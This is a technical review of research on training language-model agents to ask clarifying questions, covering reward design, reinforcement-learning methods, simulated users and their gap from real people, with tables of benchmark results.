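These figures are a little unfair to the untrained model. Its prompt described it only as a shopping assistant that should respond to the user, and didn't mention that it had to identify an item or could ask questions. The scoring also counted any reply ending in a question mark as a question. In a smaller set of episodes, 368 first replies counted as questions. At least 234 of them were offers, such as to add an item to the cart, and the model asked which item the user meant in only six. Under the definition used here, the untrained model rarely asked clarifying questions, whether or not they were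 needed.

After fine-tuning, the model asked in every ambiguous episode and in none of the others. It found the right item 99.0% of the time and earned 0.938. Training it on smaller sets showed which part of the skill was hard to learn:

| Training episodes | Decision to ask (F1) | Right item, all episodes | Right item, two or more questions needed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 real | 0.973 | 86.7% | 33% | 0.688 |
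| 11,035 real | 1.000 | 97.4% | 71% | 0.908 |
| 11,035 real and 18,600 synthetic | 1.000 | 99.0% | 88% | 0.938 |

With 150 episodes, the model learned almost perfectly when to ask. It needed thousands more to learn what to ask and when to stop, and the synthetic episodes helped most with these two skills.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Khebour and Krishnaswamy then tried to improve the fine-tuned model with three reinforcement-learning methods, running each five times. GRPO compared four complete attempts at each episode. ArCHer trains a second model, called a critic, to estimate the reward each message will lead to. BACE, their own method, leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged. That model writes one question and one answer, and a small add-on learns to choose between them, with a running list of the items still possible as one of its inputs.

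| Method | Reward | Asked the right number, two needed | Asked the right number, three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.938 | 89.1% | 66.7% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 70.2% | 35.0% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 64.7% | 34.2% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 85.3% | 83.3% |

GRPO's average includes one run that went badly. After about 8,000 training episodes, the agent in that run stopped asking second questions. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the episodes that needed more, and its reward had fallen to 0.881. The reward didn't favour this behaviour. With two items left, a guess is right half the time, earning 0.9 if right and −1.1 if wrong. That averages −0.1, whereas asking a second question guarantees 0.8.

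The way GRPO scales rewards may be partly responsible. Suppose three of the four attempts ask the second question and one guesses. A right guess beats the other attempts by 0.1 and gets an advantage of +1.73, while a wrong guess trails them by 1.9 and gets −1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the 0.1 gain count as much as the 1.9 loss, so on average the group neither encourages nor discourages guessing. Groups with several guesses do push the model towards asking, but guesses are rare when training starts from a model that nearly always asks. Only about 9% of the training episodes needed a second question, so few groups could correct a drift towards guessing.

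The paper's tables are inconsistent about GRPO's worst run. All five runs still asked first questions on the main test, but the averages on the smaller development set imply that one run asked none, even though both evaluations used the same point in training, according to the paper.

These results do not show that imitation is generally better than reinforcement learning. The oracle was designed to be close to optimal for this reward, which left little room for improvement, and ArCHer was still improving when training stopped. BACE's lead of 0.002 is negligible, and each run took 18 to 19 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 3.3 hours for fine-tuning. However, BACE can learn from the outcome of each episode, while imitation needs a program that can supply the best action at every step, which few real tasks have.

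### Why one fine-tuned model asks and another never does

After training by imitation, Khebour and Krishnaswamy's model asked clarifying questions perfectly, but Li and colleagues' model, before reinforcement learning, never asked one about a financial table. Both teams used Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters, so the base model is unlikely to explain the difference.

The amount of training differed greatly, but more training can't be the main reason. Li and colleagues made 84 updates on about 1,300 conversations, and Khebour and Krishnaswamy made 3,400 updates on 54,405 examples. But the shopping model learned when to ask from only 150 episodes, or about 14 updates if the rest of the recipe stayed the same.

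The share of examples that contain a clarifying question could matter more. By the paper's episode counts, a clarifying question was the right reply in about 60% of the shopping examples, before the researchers dropped the longest ones. Only 16% of the questions in Li and colleagues' financial dataset are ambiguous, though the share may have been higher in the conversations they selected for fine-tuning.

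A low share of examples that call for a question does the most harm when the model can't tell which requests are ambiguous. Suppose 16% of the examples call for a question, but the model can't distinguish them from the rest. After fine-tuning, it would assign asking a probability of about 16% on every request. If the test always uses the most likely reply, the model will never ask, which is what Li and colleagues observed. If the model could detect a cue that marks ambiguous requests, the probability of asking would approach 100% for those requests and 0% for clear ones.

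The shopping game has such a cue. An unambiguous episode lists one item and an ambiguous one lists several, so the list gives away whether to ask, as Khebour and Krishnaswamy acknowledge. The financial dataset has a question about "the operating loss carryforward amount" where the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model has to compare the wording with the table to see that two numbers fit, and a clear question about the same table may differ only by naming a year.

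The 150-episode result also suggests that the cue mattered more than the share of questions. If those episodes resembled the full set of real ones, only about a third needed a question. Without a usable cue, answering would then have been the likelier response every time and the model would never have asked, but it asked almost perfectly. The mathematics results also fit this explanation. A missing price is harder to notice than a list with several entries, and fine-tuning gave Qwen3-1.7B a selectivity of 70 points on those problems rather than 100.

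The effect of task variety is harder to assess because each team trained on only one kind of task, and IN3, which covers 250 categories, has too few clear test tasks for a useful comparison. More variety would probably make any one cue less reliable in training, and could help what the model learns transfer to other tasks. Adding irrelevant items to the unambiguous shopping lists, with everything else unchanged, would test the cue directly by showing whether the fine-tuned model still asked at the right times.

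### Artificial gaps and real requests

Synthetic examples can contain cues that real requests lack. Wang and colleagues removed the most obvious ones, such as "some" in place of a number. Khebour and Krishnaswamy checked for others by training a simple classifier on words and word pairs to tell synthetic episodes from real ones that needed the same number of questions. It scored 0.59 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.50 to 0.57 for separating two random halves of the real episodes. The remaining cues were therefore weak but detectable. For example, 35% of the synthetic requests named a type, colour or pattern, compared with 53% of the real ones. A language model could detect subtler differences than this classifier can.

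The questions tend to become formulaic. The shopping model learned one fixed sentence per attribute, such as "What brand is it?", because the researchers wanted to teach the decision rather than the wording. That is reasonable in a game with eleven attributes, but a request to plan a conference has no fixed list of attributes to ask about. Training a model on its own questions can also preserve its stock phrases. The model that Toles and colleagues fine-tuned still opened some replies with "A clever question!" before asking anything.

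A formula can also produce a question that sounds sensible but doesn't get the missing information. In Li and colleagues' example, a model asked the user to "provide more context" about the operating loss carryforward. The user repeated the request, and the model gave the wrong figure. Asking which period the user meant led to the right one. Both questions would raise the ask rate equally, so a developer has to check what the user's reply adds before including a question in the training set.

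Deleting a fact from an instruction also guarantees that the simulated user can supply it, since that user has the original instruction. In the shopping game, the user answers each question exactly, but Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out that real users can be vague or mistaken. A model trained only on helpful replies has no examples of what to do when the user says "I'm not sure" or answers a different question. Qian and colleagues show their model steering an evasive user back to the task, but they give only one example.

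Wang and colleagues offer the best evidence of transfer among these studies. They tested Qwen3-8B on harder mathematics problems from which people, rather than a model, had removed a premise. With reasoning off, fine-tuning raised the model's ask rate from 32.7% to 73.1% and the share of problems it solved from 21.2% to 42.3%. With reasoning on, the gains were smaller, from 28.8% to 46.2% and from 17.3% to 26.9%. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had only about 52 problems. All of them were incomplete, so the result doesn't show whether the model also asked more needless questions. The test was also limited to mathematics problems with one premise deleted, whereas an office worker's request that leaves out the fiscal year may read as if it were complete.

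## Simulated users and self-play

A fixed set of example conversations contains replies only to questions written in advance. A model that asks its own questions during training will ask others, and someone has to answer them on the spot. STaR-GATE, an early method that trains a model this way, runs 125,000 practice conversations in each round of training. At one minute each, they would take a person about 2,000 hours, so developers use simulated users instead.

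### What a simulated user knows and may reveal

Developers often start from a complete request and hide part of it from the agent. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to shorten software issues from an average of 194 words to 11. The agent receives the short version, and the simulated user has the full one.

The full version of the quarterly table request might ask for sales in euros by fiscal quarter. If the agent asks "Calendar or fiscal?", the simulated user should reply "fiscal" and not mention euros. If it gave both facts, the agent would not need to learn to ask about the currency. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore instruct their simulated user to answer only the question asked.

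A language model playing the user can also make the simulation unrealistic by solving the task itself. Someone who asks when a film came out doesn't know the date, but the model playing that person might. Berant and colleagues tell the simulated user to rely on the assistant's answer, and they discard a conversation if more than half the words in the user's final answer don't appear in the assistant's. The problem can't arise in one of their two tasks, because only the assistant sees the financial table that contains the answer.

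The agent may also ask about something the full request doesn't settle, such as whether to subtract returned goods from sales. Sun and colleagues' simulated user then declines to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". Without this rule, the language model playing the user would probably invent an answer, and the agent would learn that every question gets a useful reply. But a real person might know what to do about returns without having written it down, so the rule also makes some sensible questions look wasted.

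### STaR-GATE

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024) trained a model to ask users about their circumstances and tastes. One simulated user is Zara, an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes who grew up on the Croatian coast and likes to sail. She wants to know how to prepare for a job interview.

The method uses three models. The questioner, Mistral 7B, is the one in training and doesn't know who Zara is. The role-player, Mixtral 8x7B, has her description and answers in her voice, in under three sentences and without answering her original request. The oracle, GPT-4, also has the description and writes an ideal reply to her request. Training then goes as follows:

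1. The questioner holds ten conversations with the role-player about the same request, asking up to three questions in each.
2. A program calculates how probable the ideal reply is, according to the original questioner model, after each conversation.
3. The developer keeps the conversation that makes the ideal reply most probable and discards the other nine.
4. The current questioner writes its own reply to Zara's request, based on the conversation that was best.
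5. The developer fine-tunes the original model on the questions in that conversation and on the reply from step 4, but not on the role-player's answers.
6. The new model becomes the questioner for the next round, with different requests and personas.

Step 3 keeps the conversation s with the highest log p(g | t, s), where t is the request, g is the ideal reply and p is the probability under the original model. If a conversation reveals that Zara is an astrophysicist, the model assigns a higher probability to an ideal reply that tells her to brush up on her latest research. This probability ranks the conversations, so no one has to label any question as good or bad.

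GPT-4 then compared replies from the trained and original models, knowing the persona. Each win rate below rests on about 300 comparisons with the original model, except that the paper gives no sample size for the last one:

| Set-up | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Role-player from training (Mixtral 8x7B) | 72% after two rounds |
| Mistral 7B as role-player | 65% after two rounds |
| Gemma 7B as role-player | 62% after one round, its highest |
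| Trained questioner asks, original model writes the reply | 57% after two rounds, 50% after three |
| Llama 3 8B in all three roles | 65% after one round |

The drop with another role-player suggests that the questioner partly learned what works on Mixtral. Andukuri and colleagues also consider that the other two models may be worse at the role, and they recommend training with several role-players. With samples this size, the drop from 72% to 65% could be chance, though the drop to 62% probably isn't.

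The fourth row is more useful for judging the questions because it compares the two models' conversations while the original model writes all the replies. In that comparison, the advantage shrinks to 57% and then disappears. Most of the 72% therefore seems to come from using the answers better rather than from asking better questions. The researchers give a similar explanation, that the original model had never learned to use such a conversation.

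Step 4 was essential. A questioner trained on questions alone lost the ability to reply, and asked Zara two more questions when it should have advised her. A questioner trained on GPT-4's ideal replies learned to mention details it had not been given, and advised her to rehearse with her "pet python, Nimbus", although she has no python.

The method also depends on what the oracle includes in its ideal replies. GPT-4's reply to Zara mentions her sailing and mysterious letters she has been receiving, neither of which has much to do with job interviews. A question about her hobbies makes that reply more probable, so training can reward prying. The experiment with Llama 3 8B in every role shows that the oracle needn't be a stronger model (GPT-4 as oracle gave 66%), but it still needs full knowledge of the user to write the ideal replies. And because the questioner is prompted to ask a question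 on every turn, STaR-GATE trains it to choose questions but not to decide whether to ask one.

### Learning from a shared result

Training doesn't require an ideal reply when a program can check the final answer. In self-play, models learn by working with or against each other, and in the collaborative kind they share a reward. Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) used collaborative self-play in *Don't lie to your friends* to teach agents what they know. They argue that fine-tuning on written examples is a poor way to teach this because the examples would have to match what each model can do. For instance, an example that confidently names a capital city is a good lesson only for a model that knows the city.

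In one self-play study, agents with different search tools answer questions together, and the group earns a reward if the final answer is right. An agent that presents a guess as a fact can mislead its partners and lower everyone's reward, so training favours agents that hedge when they are unsure and search when a search would help. The agents kept these habits when they worked alone. The researchers left clarifying questions to future work, but the same setup suits training agents to ask them, since a user and an assistant also both want the right answer.

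Any method that keeps the best attempts and imitates them risks teaching the model to guess, because a lucky guess can score higher than a question. For example, if the simulated user happens to want calendar quarters, an attempt that guesses this scores slightly higher than one that asks.

Eisenstein et al. and Berant et al. both filter by the sequence of actions instead. They group attempts by what the model did, such as "answer" or "ask, then answer", average the reward within each group, and train only on attempts from the group with the highest average. In Berant et al., the average also covers the different things the user might have meant. In the quarterly table example, asking has the higher average, so the model learns to ask even from conversations where a guess would have been right. GRPO, in the opening example, compared attempts for one user at a time and pushed the model to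 answer without asking.

### Setting the price of a question

How much a question costs depends on the person and the setting. A driver talking to an assistant may prefer a short question to a long answer that covers every possibility, while someone at a desk may prefer to skim the long answer. Berant and colleagues put the price in the prompt, so that a single model can ask more or less as required. The reward for a conversation is:

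reward = accuracy − α × number of clarifying questions − β × number of words in the assistant's final answer

The model is given the values of α and β before it acts. It can answer directly, ask a question, or give an answer for each reading, in which case the simulated user picks out the one that applies. As before, asking is better than answering directly when the expected gain in accuracy is larger than the penalty for the question, which is now α. An answer with m extra words is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than β × m.

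For the quarterly table, a question gains 0.3. The agent could also build both tables, which is always right but gives the user more to read. These are the scores at different prices, leaving out the length of the first table because every option includes it:

| Price of a question (α) | Price of a second table (β × m) | Guess calendar | Ask | Build both | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 | Ask |
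| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Build both |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Guess |

Berant and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on AmbigQA and on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial tables. For each request, they generated 192 conversations under varying penalties and kept the best sequence of actions for each penalty. They then fine-tuned the model on these sequences, and repeated the whole process three times. The model could ask at most one question per conversation.

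Prompting alone didn't work. On AmbigQA, the untrained model asked more often as the penalty for asking rose, and when told to reason about the penalties first, it didn't adjust its behavior to them. The trained model asked less often as α rose and gave multiple answers less often as β rose. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't been trained on, although these fell between values used in training.

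| PACIFIC, averaged over all prices | Ambiguous: reward | Ambiguous: asked | Clear: reward | Clear: asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 42.4 | 0% | 56.9 | 0% |
| Always asks, then answers | 45.5 | 100% | 46.9 | 100% |
| Trained model | 54.3 | 42.9% | 65.7 | 20.6% |

The trained model asked questions on about a fifth of the clear requests. Questions carried no penalty in about a third of the conversations, so some of these apparently unnecessary questions did not lower the reward. The training also improved the questions. For example, one table listed "transition costs and project assets" twice, under different categories. The untrained model asked what the user meant by "less than 100 million", learned nothing and gave the wrong year, while the trained model asked which category the user meant.

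Berant and colleagues treat every reading as equally common, much as in the future-turn labels, so the model would learn to ask about the quarterly table whenever the penalty for asking is below 0.5 rather than 0.3. A developer also has to find the right α for a given user, a problem Berant and colleagues leave for later work.

### Users with preferences

People differ in more than the price they put on a question. Some will answer only at the start, or only if they can choose from a list. Sun and colleagues built an environment called UserVille around 20 such preferences, using 12 in training and holding back 8 for testing. Their training method, PPP, adds up rewards for productivity, proactivity and personalization:

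- The task result scores up to 1.
- The agent gains 0.05 if the simulated user could answer every question from the full request. It loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would send the user off to read documentation or code.
- The agent gains 0.05 for respecting the user's preference and loses up to 1 or more for violating it, depending on the preference. One user dislikes all questions, so a single question to that user costs 1.

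The training algorithm is a version of GRPO. It cuts each attempt's total to between 0 and 1 before comparing it with the group's average, so the small bonuses add nothing to a perfect result. In a preliminary test without the bonus and penalties for questions, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session and only 51% were good ones. With them it asked 1.10, of which 93% were good. (Rewards for single questions have a literature of their own.)

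Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, with GPT-5-Nano as the simulated user. The coding task was to find the functions that need changing, and the research task was to answer hard questions from a collection of web pages. All the scores below come from vague requests:

| Score out of 100 | GPT-5 | Seed, untrained | Seed, PPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: task result | 55.8 | 38.6 | 56.3 |
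| Coding: little effort for the user | 36.6 | 43.7 | 75.6 |
| Coding: follows preferences | 13.0 | 69.1 | 89.3 |
| Research: task result | 22.5 | 18.2 | 26.6 |
| Research: little effort for the user | 43.2 | 37.6 | 47.7 |
| Research: follows preferences | 71.4 | 64.8 | 76.9 |
| Average | 40.4 | 45.3 | 62.0 |

The trained agent's average is 21.6 points above GPT-5's. (The 16.7 in the abstract is the gain over the untrained Seed model, although the abstract also mentions GPT-5 among the baselines.) Nearly nine-tenths of the lead over GPT-5 comes from two of the six scores, effort and preferences on the coding task. PPP trained its agent on these two, with a similar simulated user, while GPT-5 had no such training. The two agents are practically equal on the coding result itself. The eight held-back preferences include questions in Italian, questions in capital letters and questions with a joke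 in them, which test whether an agent follows formatting instructions more than whether it is considerate.

Training raised the ask rate from 50% to 100% on vague coding requests and from 51% to 85% on vague research requests. The agent still seldom asked about complete requests. However, vague issues averaged 11 words and complete ones 194, so the agent could have used length alone to decide when to ask, just as it could have used the list of items in the shopping game. A long request with one missing fact would be a better test.

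The skill carried over to a harder task, in which the agent had to repair the code. Success on vague requests rose from 29% to about 36%, but success on complete requests fell from 55.8% to about 53%. Replacing GPT-5-Nano with four other simulated users changed the coding score by less than 2 points. All four were also GPT models, so this is little evidence about users who write differently.

*UserRL* (2025) extends the approach to eight environments that share an interface and cover tasks such as clarifying intent, persuasion and travel planning. Fine-tuning on examples before reinforcement learning was essential, which fits the observation that GRPO can't reinforce questions a model never asks. Scoring whole conversations worked better than giving finely differentiated scores to individual turns. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a wider shift from cooperative simulated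 users to vague, emotional and persona-driven ones.

### How simulated users differ from people

The direct comparisons mostly use τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline or a shop. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in its 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. For each habit, such as how often a customer is polite or repeats a request, they calculated:

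similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller rate) / (the sum of the two rates)

If people did something in 20% of conversations and a simulated user did it in 10%, their similarity score would be 67. An overall index combines these scores with how customers rated the agent and how often the agent succeeded. On this index, one group of people scored 92.7 against the others, and the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

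The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all their details at the start, showed little real uncertainty and changed course after the agent's mistakes, whereas people complained. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that makes agents look better than they are. Simulating users with a more capable model didn't reliably help, and four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation all scored below 70.

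*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the simulated user. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then ran 18 tasks with people in place of the simulated user. With American participants, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had failed all five times in simulation, and 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five.

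Luck probably explains some of that pattern. When an agent fails a task five times in a row, the task is hard but the agent has often been unlucky too, and it would do better on a sixth attempt with any customer. Averaged over all difficulty levels, the agent's success rate was only modestly higher in simulated conversations (50%) than in conversations with Americans (45%). The gap between speakers of Standard American English (51%) and speakers of African American Vernacular English (39%) is more troubling, and results with simulated customers were a poorer predictor for the second group. An agent trained only on simulated users could end up serving people who write like those users better than it serves others.

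Telling the model to write more like a person seems to have limited effect. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026, *AUTOSIM*) found that in conversational search, a prompted simulated user averaged 37.5 words per message, while real users averaged 12.8. Across several prompts, including one that demanded short messages, a classifier could still easily tell simulated sessions from real ones, scoring at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Fine-tuning the simulated user on real messages lowered the score to 0.45.

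This changed the results as well as the style. When real users' searches found little, the prompted simulated user overestimated the quality of the results by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for short messages reduced the error to 0.087, and fine-tuning reduced it to 0.014, small enough that the true error could be zero. The fine-tuned simulated users learned from people doing the same kind of search, which may be why they did much better than the specially trained ones in Zhou and colleagues' comparison.

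All three studies examine simulated users only for testing agents, but the same flaws would distort training. Suppose users can answer a question with probability k, and the agent falls back on its guess when they can't. For the quarterly table, asking is then worth k × 1 + (1 − k) × 0.7 − c, where c is the penalty for asking, so it beats guessing only when c < 0.3k. If the simulated user always knows the answer, asking is worthwhile whenever c is below 0.3. If only half of real users know which quarters their company reports in, that limit falls to 0.15, and an agent trained on the simulation will ask too much. Simulated users who volunteer details have the opposite effect, because an agent that is told everything at the start has little need to learn to ask. It isn't clear which effect is larger, and it probably varies between simulated users.

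### Trained agents with real users

STaR-GATE and the method by Berant and colleagues have been tested only on simulated users. *UserRL* reports that its models transfer to real users "in certain evaluations". The largest test of these methods is the writing study by Wu and colleagues, in which the 201 participants preferred the model trained in simulated conversations.

Sun and colleagues recruited 33 people with programming experience to fix software issues with the PPP agent, GPT-5 or the untrained Seed model:

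| | GPT-5 | Seed, untrained | Seed, PPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 3.79 | 3.45 | 3.75 |
| Issues resolved | 85% | 70% | 71% |

The PPP agent asked at least one question in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the others, and participants thought the number of questions was about right in 79% of cases. Since it resolved barely more issues than the untrained model, its higher rating probably reflects how it dealt with people. This is evidence that training on simulated users can improve work with human ones. But its 21.6-point lead over GPT-5 was gone, and GPT-5 fixed more of the code.

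Participants also reported more high-effort questions from the PPP agent than from the other two, although training had penalised these heavily. UserVille counts a question as easy if the answer is somewhere in the full request, but a person still has to find it and put it into words. Some participants complained of generic or excessive questions, and of an agent that kept repeating its questions when they couldn't supply a detail. The participants could answer more easily than most users, because the study's interface showed them the full problem description and the correct fix.

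## Rewarding the question itself

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to ask useless questions along with useful ones, because a score for the finished task doesn't show which question helped. Suppose an agent working on the quarterly table asks whether the user wants calendar or fiscal quarters, then asks whether there is anything else it should know, and builds the right table. Only the first question made a difference, but GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it reinforces both. If the agent had asked only the first question and then made an arithmetic mistake, GRPO might have discouraged the right question. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang et al., 2026) calls such attempts "honorable failures".

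Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It is worse when all the attempts in a group end the same way. Kong and colleagues found that early in training, every attempt received the same score in 31–42% of groups on two sets of conversational tasks, and in 76–81% on τ²-Bench, a customer-service test with long tasks. The model learned nothing from the outcome reward in those groups, even if some attempts contained much better questions than others. A question reward can distinguish between these attempts, but the developer needs a way to measure how good a question was.

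### How CIGAsk scores a reply

CIGAsk, the method that Li and colleagues published in September 2026, measures how much the user's reply helps a second model predict the right answer. This second model is frozen, meaning that training doesn't change it. After each question, the frozen model reads the conversation twice, once with the user's reply and once with the reply removed, and gives the probability of the right answer each time:

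information gain = ln P(right answer, with the reply) − ln P(right answer, without the reply)

The unit is the nat, and one nat means that the answer became about 2.7 times as likely. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 nats and multiplies it by 0.3 to get the reward. These are some invented probabilities:

| Effect of the reply | Without the reply | With the reply | Information gain | Reward |
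|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the missing year | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.10 nats | 0.33 |
| Repeats the request | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Misleads | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.41 nats | −0.12 |
| Confirms what was already likely | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 nats | 0.02 |
| Settles a very uncertain case | 0.01 | 0.90 | 4.50 nats, cut to 2 | 0.60 |

Both probability measurements include the question, so its wording earns no reward by itself. The reward depends on their ratio, so a reply that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.03 to 0.09 earns the same 0.33 as one that raises it from 0.30 to 0.90.

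CIGAsk then assigns each reward to the question that earned it, instead of spreading it over the whole attempt. From each reward, it subtracts the average reward for all the questions in the group, then divides by their standard deviation. If a group contains two questions, the better one gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.3 or 0.003. If a group contains only one question, its reward equals the average, so it gets no advantage however good it was. The information-gain reward can therefore teach a model which question to ask, but it gives the model little direct incentive to ask one.

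A separate bonus supplies that reason. It requires a label that marks each request as ambiguous or clear:

| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

GRPO compares attempts at the same request, so only the difference within a row matters. The difference is 0.6 for an ambiguous request and 0.3 for a clear one. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, the bonus therefore encourages asking about ambiguous requests twice as strongly as it discourages asking about clear ones.

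### What happens without each reward

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial tables, 16% of them ambiguous, and then repeated the training without one or both of these rewards. Every version kept the outcome reward, which measures how many words the final answer shares with the right one. The same measure, on a scale of 0 to 100, gives the answer scores here:

| Rewards added to the outcome reward | Ask rate | False-ask rate | Selectivity | Answer score | Answer score when it asked |
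|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain and bonus | 87.3% | 26.0% | 61.3 points | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| Bonus only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 59.6 points | 74.4 | 70.0 |
| Information gain only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 13.5 points | 73.6 | 73.3 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 5.2 points | 68.3 | 65.7 |
| Fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 58.1 | n/a |

The bonus accounts for most of the asking. Adding it to the information-gain reward raised the ask rate from 17.1% to 87.3%. Adding the information-gain reward to the bonus raised the ask rate by 11 points and the false-ask rate by 9, so selectivity hardly changed. (The outcome reward alone raised the ask rate slightly, though it started from a model that never asked.)

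The information-gain reward added about 5 points to the answer score, with or without the bonus. Better questions can't explain all of this gain. The two versions without the bonus asked questions on only 4% and 6% of requests, so nearly all of the difference between their scores must come from requests they answered directly, where the information-gain reward doesn't apply. Either the reward has some indirect benefit, or two training runs can differ by 5 points by chance.

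The improvement could well be due to chance, because every figure comes from a single run. A bonus of 0.3 raised the answer score from 73.6 to 79.5, but bonuses of 0.1 and 0.5 lowered it to about 70. It would be odd for a small bonus to hurt, a medium one to help and a large one to hurt again, so this pattern also suggests chance. The researchers compared these sizes on the same 1,952 questions that they used for the main results, which may have made the size they chose look better than it is.

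The effect on the ask rate is much better supported. The model asked for clarification on 17% of the ambiguous requests without a bonus, 68% with a bonus of 0.1, and 79% with a bonus of 0.5. The full method also produced high ask rates in two other models, 81.3% for Gemma 2 9B and 71.2% for Zephyr 7B. Their false-ask rates were only 3.1% and 4.4%, so the 26.0% in the main experiment may be specific to that model or that run.

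Better evidence that the information-gain reward improves questions comes from a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. Without this reward, the model asked about as often, but its answer score after asking fell almost to zero. Li and colleagues call this version "outcome-only", although it still received the bonus.

The method also carried over to other data. After training on financial tables, the model asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in one general-knowledge set and 9.4% in another. When it had to answer directly, it did as well as the original Qwen model. But the researchers tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters. Many developers also lack labels showing which requests are ambiguous, so the researchers suggest sampling several responses instead and checking how much they differ in meaning.

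### Why the scoring model is frozen

If the model in training scored its own questions, the same question could earn a different reward after each update. Li and colleagues tested this by letting the current model do the scoring. The ask rate fell from 87.3% to 23.3%, and the answer score fell from 79.5 to 60.7. The average reward rose only from 0.47 to 0.53 during training, compared with 0.62 to 0.78 with the frozen model.

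This comparison again has only one run of each version. Two of the methods below use the current model as the scorer, and both reportedly lead to steady improvement in training, so freezing the scorer may matter less for other rewards than it did here.

### Rewarding a change in the agent's next action

CIGAsk requires a known right answer, which is easy to provide for a number in a table but harder for a holiday plan. InfoPO avoids this requirement by using the agent's next action. After each reply, it calculates how probable that action was, and how probable the same action would have been if the reply had read "No information found." The reward is the average difference in log-probability per token.

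If the user replies "fiscal" and the agent writes code that groups sales by fiscal quarter, the code is much more probable with the reply than without it, so the question gets a high reward. If the agent asks "Shall I begin?" and the user says yes, the agent would probably have done the same without asking, so the question gets almost no reward. The method treats search results and other tool outputs the same way, so it also rewards useful searches.

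A misleading reply can also change the agent's next action, so a large change in behaviour isn't always an improvement. InfoPO therefore combines the information reward with the outcome reward. It gives the information reward the most weight when all attempts in a group have the same final score, and reduces that weight towards zero as the scores spread out.

Kong and colleagues also prove that an agent can't succeed reliably without a minimum amount of information. If the user could have any of M equally likely goals and the agent is to identify the right one with probability 1 − δ, then:

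total information gain ≥ ln M − h(δ) − δ ln(M − 1)

Here h(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ), which measures the uncertainty left at an error rate of δ. With two equally likely readings, the agent needs at least 0.69 nats to be right every time and 0.37 nats to be right 90% of the time. Even with enough information, the agent can still build the table badly. The bound applies to an idealised reward that compares the agent's behaviour with its average over all possible replies, whereas the actual reward uses the placeholder text.

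The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B with a simulated user, without fine-tuning them beforehand. On ColBench, where an agent discusses requirements with the user and then writes Python code, InfoPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 14.0% to 42.6%, compared with 35.2% for the best competing reinforcement-learning method. On τ²-Bench, InfoPO beat the best competitor by only about 1 point in each of the three domains. Scoring every reply twice increased training time by about 63% on average.

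When trained with only InfoPO's information reward and not its outcome reward, the larger model's average over all the tests fell from 0.455 to 0.312, not far above the 0.267 it had before training. The smaller model did slightly worse than before training. These are scores for finished tasks, so they don't show whether InfoPO makes a model more selective about when to ask.

### Rewarding belief in the user's true goal

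Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, left the agent unchanged and trained a second model to ask questions for it. This small model, the clarifier, reads the conversation after each tool call and decides whether to put a question to the user. Its reward, in a paper from June 2026, is the change in the probability that it assigns to a written description of the user's goal:

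reward = average log-probability per token of the goal, with the question and reply − the same average without them

Staying silent changes nothing and earns 0. In one example, Olivia Lopez wants to exchange a pair of black sneakers for grey leather ones and pay with a gift card. If the clarifier asks her to confirm that she wants the grey sneakers, she says yes, the average moves from −3.26 to −3.32, and the question earns −0.05. If it asks how she wants to pay, she names the gift card, the average rises to −2.62, and the question earns 0.65, which means that each token of her goal has become about 1.9 times as likely on average.

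Her second reply also describes the shoes she is returning, which the question didn't ask about. Those details are also part of the goal, so some of the 0.65 may be credit for information the simulated user volunteered.

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 2,676 points taken from τ-bench conversations and tested it on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, these were the results:

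| Clarifier | Questions per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 4.2 | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 1.3 | 17.8% |
| None, but the user explains everything at the start | 0 | 18.0% |

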